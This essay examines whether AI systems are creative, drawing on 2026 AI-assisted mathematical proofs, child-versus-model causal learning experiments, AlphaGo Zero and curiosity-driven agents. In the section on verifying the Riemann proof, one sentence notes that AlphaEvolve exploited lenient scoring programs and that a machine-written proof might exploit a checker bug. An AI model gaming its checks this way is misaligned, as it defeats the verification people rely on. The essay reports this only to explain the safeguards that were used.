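Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with well-chosen spacing gives more. Suppose neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart. Points five steps away along a row or column are then one unit away, and because 3² + 4² = 5², so are points three steps away in one direction and four in the other. Each point away from the edge has 12 partners, so a large grid has about 6*n* pairs. Other spacings give each point more partners, but that number grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

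On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. The model described an infinite family of arrangements with a "polynomial improvement", which means at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. However small δ is, these arrangements have more pairs than any grid once *n* is large enough.

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, give a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves. They trace its crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to three earlier groups of researchers. The ideas come from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers and seems to have little to do with dots on a page. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the tools as old and their use here as apparently new.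 In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity.

Daniel Litt, one of the nine, called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, so they understood the idea well enough to use it.

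Several of the experts OpenAI consulted nevertheless told Scientific American that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample. Such a proof usually needs a new insight that mathematicians can then apply elsewhere. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine experts, attributed the model's success partly to stamina, since AI systems can pursue unpromising approaches for longer than people without getting overwhelmed.

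A second counterexample, to the Jacobian conjecture, followed in July. A *polynomial map* turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a map stretches or shrinks volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5 after Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified it. Such a counterexample is fairly easy to check, because one can calculate the stretching factor and find two inputs that give the same output. But one can't tell from the finished formula whether it came from a clever idea or a long search.

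Some of these systems have also contradicted the literature they presumably learned from. Quanta Magazine describes an AI's discovery of a mathematical object that, according to an influential 1996 paper, could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. A model that could only paraphrase published work would have been more likely to repeat the claim than to refute it.

### Navier-Stokes and the dispute over credit

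The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had shown that one can. Scientific American explains that under rare conditions the equations make a fluid's speed infinite at some points, which cannot happen in nature. OpenAI says Lean has certified the proof.

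Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy over several years. They apply an outside force to the fluid to drive it towards breakdown. For any motion you can write down, you can use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it, so it is easy to make a fluid break down with a force that becomes infinite. The hard part is designing a motion that breaks down while the force stays smooth. Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock".

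Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem, starting from the same programme. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, they posted papers showing that certain related fluid equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

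Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge posted a cryptic message at the end of August, which people at OpenAI took to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. On 1 September OpenAI set a powerful model to work on several problems. It spent millions of dollars on computing and announced its solution a week later. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result on 20 November.

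Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already worked out how to approach the problem. OpenAI's model then completed a construction that specialists had not managed to finish, which is a considerable achievement but weak evidence that the model could have found the approach itself. Who behaved badly has no bearing on how inventive the model was.

### Approaching the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is

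ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of *s*, including complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at the negative even numbers. All its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that their real part is always 1/2.

The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If no zero has a real part above θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is wrong by at most about *x*^θ, ignoring a comparatively small factor. For example, the Riemann hypothesis would limit the error for primes below 10¹⁰⁰, of which there are about 4 × 10⁹⁷, to roughly 10⁵⁰. A θ of 0.9 would limit it only to about 10⁹⁰.

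In August, Anthropic reported that staff had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude built on their work to raise that minimum to 67.2%. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 subordinate copies of itself check its approaches, while people mostly offered encouragement. This looks a lot like generate-and-test, although the candidates were mathematical arguments rather than moves on a board.

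James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said at the time that there was "no pathway" from those methods to the full hypothesis. Even a result of 100% wouldn't have proved the hypothesis. If only the tenth, hundredth and thousandth zeros and so on were in the wrong place, the share in the right place would still approach 100%, but the hypothesis would be false.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, and counts of the results in them vary. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* gives 706 significant results, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives 377. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

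The most important result was a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, which states that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have real parts no greater than some fixed θ below 1. Until then, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts as close to 1 as you like. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis follow from this weaker version.

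The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require them. It drew on hidden connections between existing concepts, and relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with many of its ingredients but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

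### The proof of 20 November

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, rather than as a mathematical paper. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7.

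No person could read such a proof, so everything depended on the checking. AlphaEvolve had exploited lenient scoring programs, and a huge machine-written proof might in principle exploit a bug in a proof checker. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people behind Lean and its main library of mathematics declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct, for four reasons:

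- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of the library before Alpöge's proof appeared.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several checkers had accepted the proof. Two of these come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

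The volunteers ran the final checks on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute malicious code. Programmers have written versions of Lean's core in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another (*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Hindustan Times).

The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checking all five theorems in the release, including the generalised version. He found no errors, and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof by more than 99%, to about 76,000 lines, or about 1,900 pages at 40 lines to a page. That version also passed Rubinstein's checks. The size of the cut suggests that most of the original length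 had little to do with the ideas.

There is very little reason left to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report on the work as of 1 December, mentions minor technical objections but no serious error. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the Clay Institute had not yet decided whether to award the prize, whose rules date from before AI could contribute to a proof in this way.

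### What Claude contributed

Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov wanted to show that certain equations have few solutions. In outline, he built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

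To find repeated zeros, one checks whether the polynomial's derivatives are also zero. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative, so Stepanov's method doesn't carry over directly. Alpöge instead uses a chain of transformations called *theta lifts*, in which each link replaces one repetition. He credits Claude with suggesting how long the chain should be. For a sum over primes up to *X*, it needs about √*X* links, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge predicts in the note that this suggestion will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The blogger thezvi quotes the note at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

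He also writes there that he had them combine two ideas from a simplified problem and guided them to the right setting, after which Claude moved ahead of him. His timeline begins with a Stepanov-style argument from OpenAI's October release and ends on 16 November. If this is right, another company's AI system partly inspired the strategy.

We should treat this division of credit cautiously. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he based his description of Claude's contributions on a machine-written summary that he warned "might make zero sense". He hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing he used. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The comparison fits what Alpöge has said, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much he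 guided Claude.

### A valid proof that nobody understands

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Every step follows in a valid proof, but an intelligible proof also lets a reader see why the theorem is true and which steps matter most. No proof checker tests for intelligibility.

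*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first gives an upper limit for a certain sum over primes across very long ranges. The second shows that a zero with too large a real part would push the sum above that limit. For instance, a zero with real part 0.6 would cause swings of about *x*^0.6, while the limit is slightly above *x*^0.5. The third uses the symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each zero on the right of Riemann's line with one on the left, so ruling out zeros on the right also rules out those on the left.

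Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. According to Root.cz, one of its central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest example of this kind of argument, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000, smaller than 1,000 and not negative must be 0.

The accounts written for human readers are weakest on this first stage. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit, but reduces the limit to thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove. Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* and notes that it doesn't prove the key bound. Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and no human had completed an independent review of them by 1 December.

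In his note, Alpöge mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable "slop", and many newspapers repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later said the figure was a joke and apologised, so it is not evidence that Claude explains itself badly.

Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Conrad has a point about mathematicians' duty to their colleagues, but a proof that is hard to understand can still be original. Claude may have introduced a powerful new concept hidden in the code, or it may have joined thousands of familiar steps together. Both remain possible until someone can explain the first stage.

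A comparison with human work may eventually help. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of a proof he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, said the draft takes a completely different approach and has no major gaps, though Masullo says it isn't fit for submission. If he can finish it, mathematicians can compare the ideas a person needed with the ones Claude used.

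### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure the Riemann hypothesis would require either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between two unconnected areas. These possibilities roughly match Boden's transformational and combinational creativity. The May and October proofs made new connections. Nobody knows yet which description fits the November proof. Keating's first impression was that it uses "completely different ingredients" from the October one, while Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran his own check, told Eisenstadt and Metz (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*)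 that the proof builds on the work of many mathematicians.

Sceptics can therefore argue that AI systems have become extremely good at using other people's concepts but haven't shown they can invent important ones. Mathematicians call inventing such concepts *theory building*. Hindustan Times gives the example of negative numbers. Without them, two minus three has no answer, however fast you calculate. Similarly, Boolos's inference had a short proof only after somebody had defined the right collection.

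One reply is that most human mathematics also extends existing programmes. Alpöge and Buckmaster built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work just as OpenAI's model did, and nobody concludes that they lack imagination. This is a good answer to the claim that the systems aren't creative at all, but it doesn't address the claim that they lack the rarer ability to change a field as Riemann did.

Finding the right combination of old ideas can also be very hard. If a field has 10,000 known ideas, there are about 167 billion ways to choose three of them, too many for even a computer program to explore in depth. Specialists in prime numbers knew many of the ideas used in the October proof but hadn't combined them.

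The results since September have changed the sceptics' case. Until then, the best-known successes were counterexamples, improvements to known bounds, and a breakdown result that followed an existing plan. The October and November results prove deep positive statements about the primes, and the experts consulted in May had said that such proofs usually need new insights. But the October proof didn't need a new concept, so we can't assume that the November one did. The October proof also shows that mathematicians can be wrong about which problems require new concepts, so a system that can't build theories may get much further than sceptics expected.

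Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of move 37. The surprise was comparable, since Tao had reportedly suggested 2050 as a possible date only weeks earlier. But Go players could see the whole of move 37 on the board and start learning from it at once, while mathematicians can't yet do the same with the proof's main idea, if it has one.

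We also can't tell from these successes how often the systems fail, because failed attempts rarely make the news. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the successes doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The value of a new concept usually becomes clear when people use it on other problems. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. Its formal proof assumes three theorems from the literature, and Root.cz reports that someone still has to check that the proof states them correctly.

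## Whether creativity requires learning as humans do

Developers trained the AI systems behind the 2026 proofs on an enormous amount of human writing and then on problems with checkable answers. Unlike children, the systems never handled objects or grew up among people. Someone could treat mathematics as a special case and still hold that creativity in other fields depends on learning the way people do.

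Human learning has several parts, and a system can have some of them without the others. For each part, the table lists a reason to think creativity needs it and the kind of case that would count against that claim.

| Part of human learning | Why creativity might need it | What would be a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A body and senses | People find new uses for things partly by handling them | A system with no body that finds a use nobody had described |
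| Active exploration in childhood | Trying things out reveals facts that nobody can pass on | An inventive system that never explored as a child does |
| Learning from few examples | A really new problem comes with few examples | A system that needs millions of examples but still invents |
| Curiosity | Someone who only wants a reward may stop at the first success | A discovery by a system that pursues only a goal set by others |
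| Immersion in a culture | Culture supplies ideas to combine and standards to judge them by | Original work by a system that never saw any human work |

A good counterexample shows that creativity is possible without one part of human learning. That part might still help a great deal, and creativity might be impossible if all five parts were missing.

### The case for learning like a child

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that machines would have to go beyond the neural networks of the time to learn as people do. Such machines should build models of cause and effect that explain the world, not just recognise patterns in it. They should start from intuitive theories of physics and psychology, such as the expectation that a dropped cup will fall. They should also build new ideas out of familiar parts and use earlier learning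 to pick up new tasks quickly.

Causal knowledge would help with invention. Somebody who knows why a bucket holds water can work out that a rubber boot would hold it too. But Lake and colleagues were describing what a *human-like* machine needs. Their argument makes human-like learning necessary for creativity only if a machine can't invent another way, or can't acquire causal knowledge another way.

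In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), the developmental psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik argue more directly that language models don't innovate. They describe the models as a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries, which passes on what people already know. They accept that passing on knowledge can involve some generalising. If you know that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf, you can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They think more striking innovations require causal knowledge or exploration that goes beyond what others have passed on. Children get this by acting on the world and seeing what happens, whereas nothing in a language model's training is designed to find out what is true. An earlier version of the paper, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), adds that a child's learning is embodied in the physical world.

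This describes the language models of 2023 better than those of 2026. Developers now reward models for answers that a program has verified, so the feedback no longer comes only from human text and opinion. Yiu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning systems which act on a world come closer to seeking the truth. But most of the tasks a program can check are in mathematics and programming, and a model may still know about teapots only from people's writing and photographs.

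### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and colleagues tested their claim with problems about tools. In one, participants had to draw a circle without a compass, and could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. People often mention rulers and compasses together, but the teapot is the right choice because you can trace around it. In a separate task, participants said which object went best with the compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The table gives the share of expected answers from 42 children, 30 adults and five language models.

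| | Picks the object that goes with the tool | Picks the object that does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

When choosing an object to do the job, text-davinci-003 scored below the roughly 33% expected from random choices, so it was favoring the wrong objects rather than guessing. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for tool innovation.

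Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, interpret the same numbers differently. GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 percentage points, but the children trailed the adults by 10.5, and nobody concluded that children can't innovate. They then wrote 20 new problems, so that no model could have seen the answers in its training data, and added a second tempting but useless object to each. GPT-4o scored about 12 points below people when told to name only its choice, but it scored 85%, less than one point below people, when told to consider each object first. In a second experiment with similar instructions, it scored 86.0% and people scored 88.2%.

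The older GPT-3.5 never chose a wig to sweep a floor, because it treated wigs as hair accessories. GPT-4o chose the wig every time, and its answers compared the hair to a broom's bristles. GPT-4o was less reliable when Gjerde and colleagues offered nine objects instead of four. It scored 71.0%, compared with 79.1% for people, though in that test the researchers didn't tell it to consider each object separately.

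One problem in the set does suggest that a body helps. The task was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, and the right choice was a ruler. Eighty per cent of people chose it, but both GPT models did very badly and usually picked a vegetable peeler, on the grounds that a ruler isn't sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be difficult to learn, without having handled such objects, that a thin, hard edge will go through a soft vegetable. That is plausible, but it is a single question, and a sentence in a cookery book could teach the same fact. A model since trained on their paper may already have learned it.

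### Blickets

The other experiments use a *blicket detector*, a machine that lights up when someone puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. The word is made up and the machine is unfamiliar so that no one can rely on what they have heard from others. A *disjunctive* machine needs only one blicket to light up, while a *conjunctive* machine needs two together.

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues let 85 children aged four and five play with a virtual detector and three objects. The children usually lit up the detector in under half a minute, then went on playing for two or three minutes, often repeating combinations. This looks like curiosity about how the machine works, although the researchers asked each child after the first success whether they wanted to try something else. The children's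 conclusions were imperfect but better than chance.

Computer programs did much worse. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), Kosoy, Chan and colleagues trained reinforcement learning programs on the task for up to 3 million steps. The programs learned to handle the kinds of machine they had practised on but did poorly on the kinds the researchers had held back. The researchers acknowledge that the programs may have had too few kinds of machine to learn from. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the language models GPT-3 and PaLM also failed to work out the causal structure from a description of what had happened.

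Newer models do far better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, gave adults and six language models a version of the task with four objects and let them choose their own tests. The table shows how often the adults and models identified both the rule and the right objects.

| | Conjunctive machine | Disjunctive machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
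| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

A simplified example shows why conjunctive machines are harder. Suppose you know that exactly two of the objects A, B, C and D are blickets. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, so there are 12 possible explanations. If A lights the machine by itself, the machine must be disjunctive and A must be a blicket, which leaves only three explanations. If A does nothing, nine are left. No single object can light a conjunctive machine, so after A, B and C have each failed, you know the rule but still have to choose among all six pairs.

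Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models did worse than the "top" humans on conjunctive machines, but they defined the top humans as those with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and when it succeeded on a conjunctive machine it used about as many tests (10.4, compared with 11.2).

This undermines the claim that a system has to learn about causes as a child does before it can discover a new cause. It doesn't show that exploration is unimportant, because GPT-5 chose its own tests. Adults who only watched another person's tests had the same evidence as the person who chose them, but on conjunctive machines they identified the right objects 45% of the time, compared with 69% for those who chose.

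It is unclear how much of the solution GPT-5 had to discover. Yiu and colleagues found in 2023 that some models cited the team's own blicket papers in their answers. A model that has learned from those papers that some machines need two blickets already has the least obvious part of the solution. Samiei and colleagues called the objects "nexioms" for their human participants, but the task is still easy to recognize.

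### AlphaGo Zero and natural selection

AlphaGo, the program that played move 37, began by learning from human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games or guidance, and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random. It chose each move with a neural network and a tree search, much as AlphaGo did. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its suggested moves better matched those selected by the search, and its predictions of the winner better matched the actual result. The improved network then made the next searches better. After three days, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the program had come up with new moves and beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. The original was the version that had beaten a world champion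 (Google DeepMind, 2017).

If a new and effective move in Go can be creative, then AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample for four of the five parts in the table. It has no body. Its only goal was to win, so it had no curiosity. It saw no human games, so it learned nothing from the culture around Go. It also didn't learn from just a few examples. It played millions of games, whereas a person who played ten a day for 60 years would play about 219,000. It did explore in a way, though not as a child does, because it learned by trying moves and seeing what happened.

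It is unclear how far this applies beyond games. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, so it could play as many practice games as it needed, and each game ended with a clear winner. A program writing novels has no comparable rule for determining which one is better. People also invented Go, chose it as the problem and decided what counts as success.

Natural selection has neither of these limits, since nobody wrote its rules or set its goal. Organisms vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and over many generations this has produced eyes, echolocation and at least four separate kinds of flying animal. Many organisms have senses and some are curious, but the process that produced them has no senses, curiosity or culture. It shows that a process can produce new, working designs without learning as an individual does, though one can refuse to call it creative because nobody is doing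 the creating.

Evolution is also extremely slow. Life began more than 3 billion years ago, and most of the variants that had an effect were harmful. An inventor who wants a result this year can't work that way. Computer simulations of evolution are much faster, as the digital organisms and walking robots described earlier show, but someone has to build the simulated world and usually decides what to reward.

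AlphaGo Zero and natural selection do resemble a child playing with a blicket detector in one way, which is that something outside the learner's existing beliefs determines whether an attempt works. For AlphaGo Zero it is the result of a game, for natural selection the survival of an animal, and for the child a light on the machine. Yiu and colleagues may therefore be right that innovation needs contact with something that can prove an idea wrong. But that is a much weaker requirement than learning like a human, and a language model meets it in mathematics when it submits its proofs to Lean.

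### Artificial curiosity

Engineers can also give a program a simple form of curiosity. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent that predicts what it will observe next and earns a reward for being wrong. A common version of the reward is

reward = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

where the bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers. As the agent learns to predict a place, the reward there shrinks, so it moves on to somewhere less familiar. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, including Atari games. The agents never received any reward for their scores, but did surprisingly well. This may be because a player who keeps losing sees the same opening scenes again and again, and they soon become predictable.

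The method has a well-known weakness, the *noisy TV problem*. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a screen that switches to a random image whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent can never learn to predict the next image, so its prediction error never falls, and it gets the most reward by watching the screen forever.

Schmidhuber soon proposed rewarding the fall in prediction error instead, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Suppose an agent can visit a room with a puzzle or a room with a random screen. Its error falls from 10 to 6, 3 and 1 over four visits to the puzzle, but is always 7 at the screen. If the reward is the error itself, the agent visits the puzzle once and then leaves for the screen, where it gets 7 instead of 6. If the reward is the drop in error since the last visit, the agent gets 4, 3 and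 2 at the puzzle and nothing at the screen.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a test of this problem on a grid of 900 squares. Half of them always look the same, and the other half show 200 random binary digits that change on every visit. The best prediction for a random digit is 0.5, which over 200 digits leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, an agent with one of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards still had an error of 7.1 on the predictable squares, so it had apparently learned almost nothing about them. An agent with another of his 1991 rewards reduced that error to 2.9.

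A reward for falling prediction error excludes television static, as does the definition of open-endedness that Rocktäschel's team proposed. But the reward doesn't distinguish what is worth knowing from everything else the agent can learn to predict. An agent might learn the position of every scratch on a table, even though none of them matters.

AlphaGo Zero found new moves without a reward for curiosity, but every game gave it a win or loss to learn from. Curiosity matters more in tasks where success is so rare that a program rewarded only for success would never begin to learn.

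### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that AI systems have to play without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player is never told the objective and has to explore, work out how the game responds to its actions and decide what to aim for. The games depend on basic ideas about objects and space. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expresses the hope that counting actions will allow a formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. The score therefore depends on both whether a system finishes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

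People can solve all the games. When the foundation released them in March 2026, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also by the foundation. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to help the model keep track of a long session.

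*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models learn the games. It covers 144 successful attempts by 64 participants, who were asked to think aloud as they played, and 119 by language models with various harnesses. Both groups used analogies. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from *Super Mario*, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. A model compared another game to peg solitaire.

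The clearest difference was in how people and the models explored. When people acted to gain information, they explored something unfamiliar without a particular hypothesis in 40.6% of their actions, compared with 10.7% for the models. Some of this difference comes from the classification, because 35.5% of the models' information-seeking actions fell into more than one category, compared with 0.1% of people's. Both groups tested a hypothesis in about 49% of these actions. People also described a rule only roughly in half of their attempts, compared with 14.3% for the models, for example by saying that an enemy "follows" them without working out its exact delay.

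Playful exploration didn't make people faster. On average, people took 90.8 actions to recognise a rule after first triggering it, compared with 24.4 for the models. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues had told people that detailed commentary mattered more than speed, and because these 25 games are public, so the developers of the harnesses could study them beforehand.

These results are good evidence that a system trained largely on human text can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world by acting in it. In 2023 Yiu and colleagues gave language models only a written description of the children's tests, so the models could not explore. The results are weaker evidence about creativity. Each game's designers chose its rules and goal, so a player who works them out achieves personal novelty at most, and the task does not include designing a better game.

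The low scores in March were equally weak evidence that AI systems lacked creativity. Two months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. It was a different model from the one that had scored 0.50%, but skill at exploring strange games and skill at original mathematics do seem able to develop quite separately.

### Is creativity learned from human work borrowed?

Arguments about human-like learning often run together what a system learns *from* and how it learns. The table separates them.

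| | Learns from human works | Learns without them |
|---|---|---|
| Learns in a human way | A child who grows up with books | A toddler finding out what a spoon can do |
| Learns in another way | A language model | AlphaGo Zero |

A language model depends on people as much as any child does, and probably more, but it learns differently. It can therefore be a counterexample to the claim that creativity requires learning as humans do, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim that creativity requires a human culture.

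The same distinction applies to having a body. GPT-4o could work out that a wig would sweep a floor because people who have touched hair and brooms have written about both. Its success shows that a system can find new uses for objects without having a body of its own, but not that it could do so without drawing on the experience of people who have one.

A language model's creativity is borrowed in the sense that its materials came from people. But so did many of Bob Dylan's, and that doesn't make his songs borrowed. A more serious charge would be that the finished idea already existed in somebody's work. That is true of many things language models write, and the experiments described earlier show how easily small models repeat their training data. As far as anyone knows, it isn't true of the unit distance proof. Its tools came from earlier number theorists, but none of them had used those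 tools to disprove the conjecture.

A sceptic can reply that humanity as a whole had nobody to borrow from. Somebody made the first cave painting, while no language model has learned to write without human text. That difference is real, but it is between a species and a single system. No individual person invented language, painting and mathematics alone, and a child who grew up without any of them would be unlikely to write a sonnet. Nobody has tested whether a large group of AI systems could build a culture from nothing, at least not on anything like that scale.

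AlphaGo Zero learned Go without seeing any human games and beat a program that had learned from them, which suggests that human examples may sometimes be only a shortcut. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. Much of the value of a novel or a joke depends on what people find moving or funny, so a system that knew nothing about people could not tell a good one from a bad one. Making art for a human audience therefore seems to require some knowledge of human culture, mainly to judge the work. A system could get that knowledge by reading or from people's reactions, without growing up as a human does.

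## Whether creativity requires agency, consciousness or mental imagery

A system could produce new, surprising and valuable things without learning as people do, but many philosophers would still not call it creative, because they think creativity also depends on how a thing is made. Different philosophers say the maker must act on purpose, out of curiosity, with skill and judgement, consciously, or by using imagination.

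### Snowflakes and spilled paint

Philosophers usually add a condition like this because luck and nature can also produce new and beautiful things. Berys Gaut imagines someone who walks through a studio and knocks over some paints, which land on a canvas and happen to form a beautiful, original picture. The picture is new and valuable, but the person was only clumsy. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, argue that real creativity is an expression of agency. Langland-Hassan quotes their example of a snowflake, which is unique and intricate although the water that formed it isn't creative. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

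1. To call something creative is to praise whoever made it.
2. Praise makes sense only for what an agent does intentionally.
3. So real creativity requires an agent who acts intentionally.
4. It isn't clear that AI programs are agents.
5. So it isn't clear that they are really creative.

This is more cautious than saying that computers can't be creative, because a program might turn out to be an agent. The second premise is also open to doubt. People praise a wine for its flavour without thinking that the grapes did anything on purpose. Similarly, someone who calls a chess program's move creative might mean that it is good and unexpected, without crediting the program.

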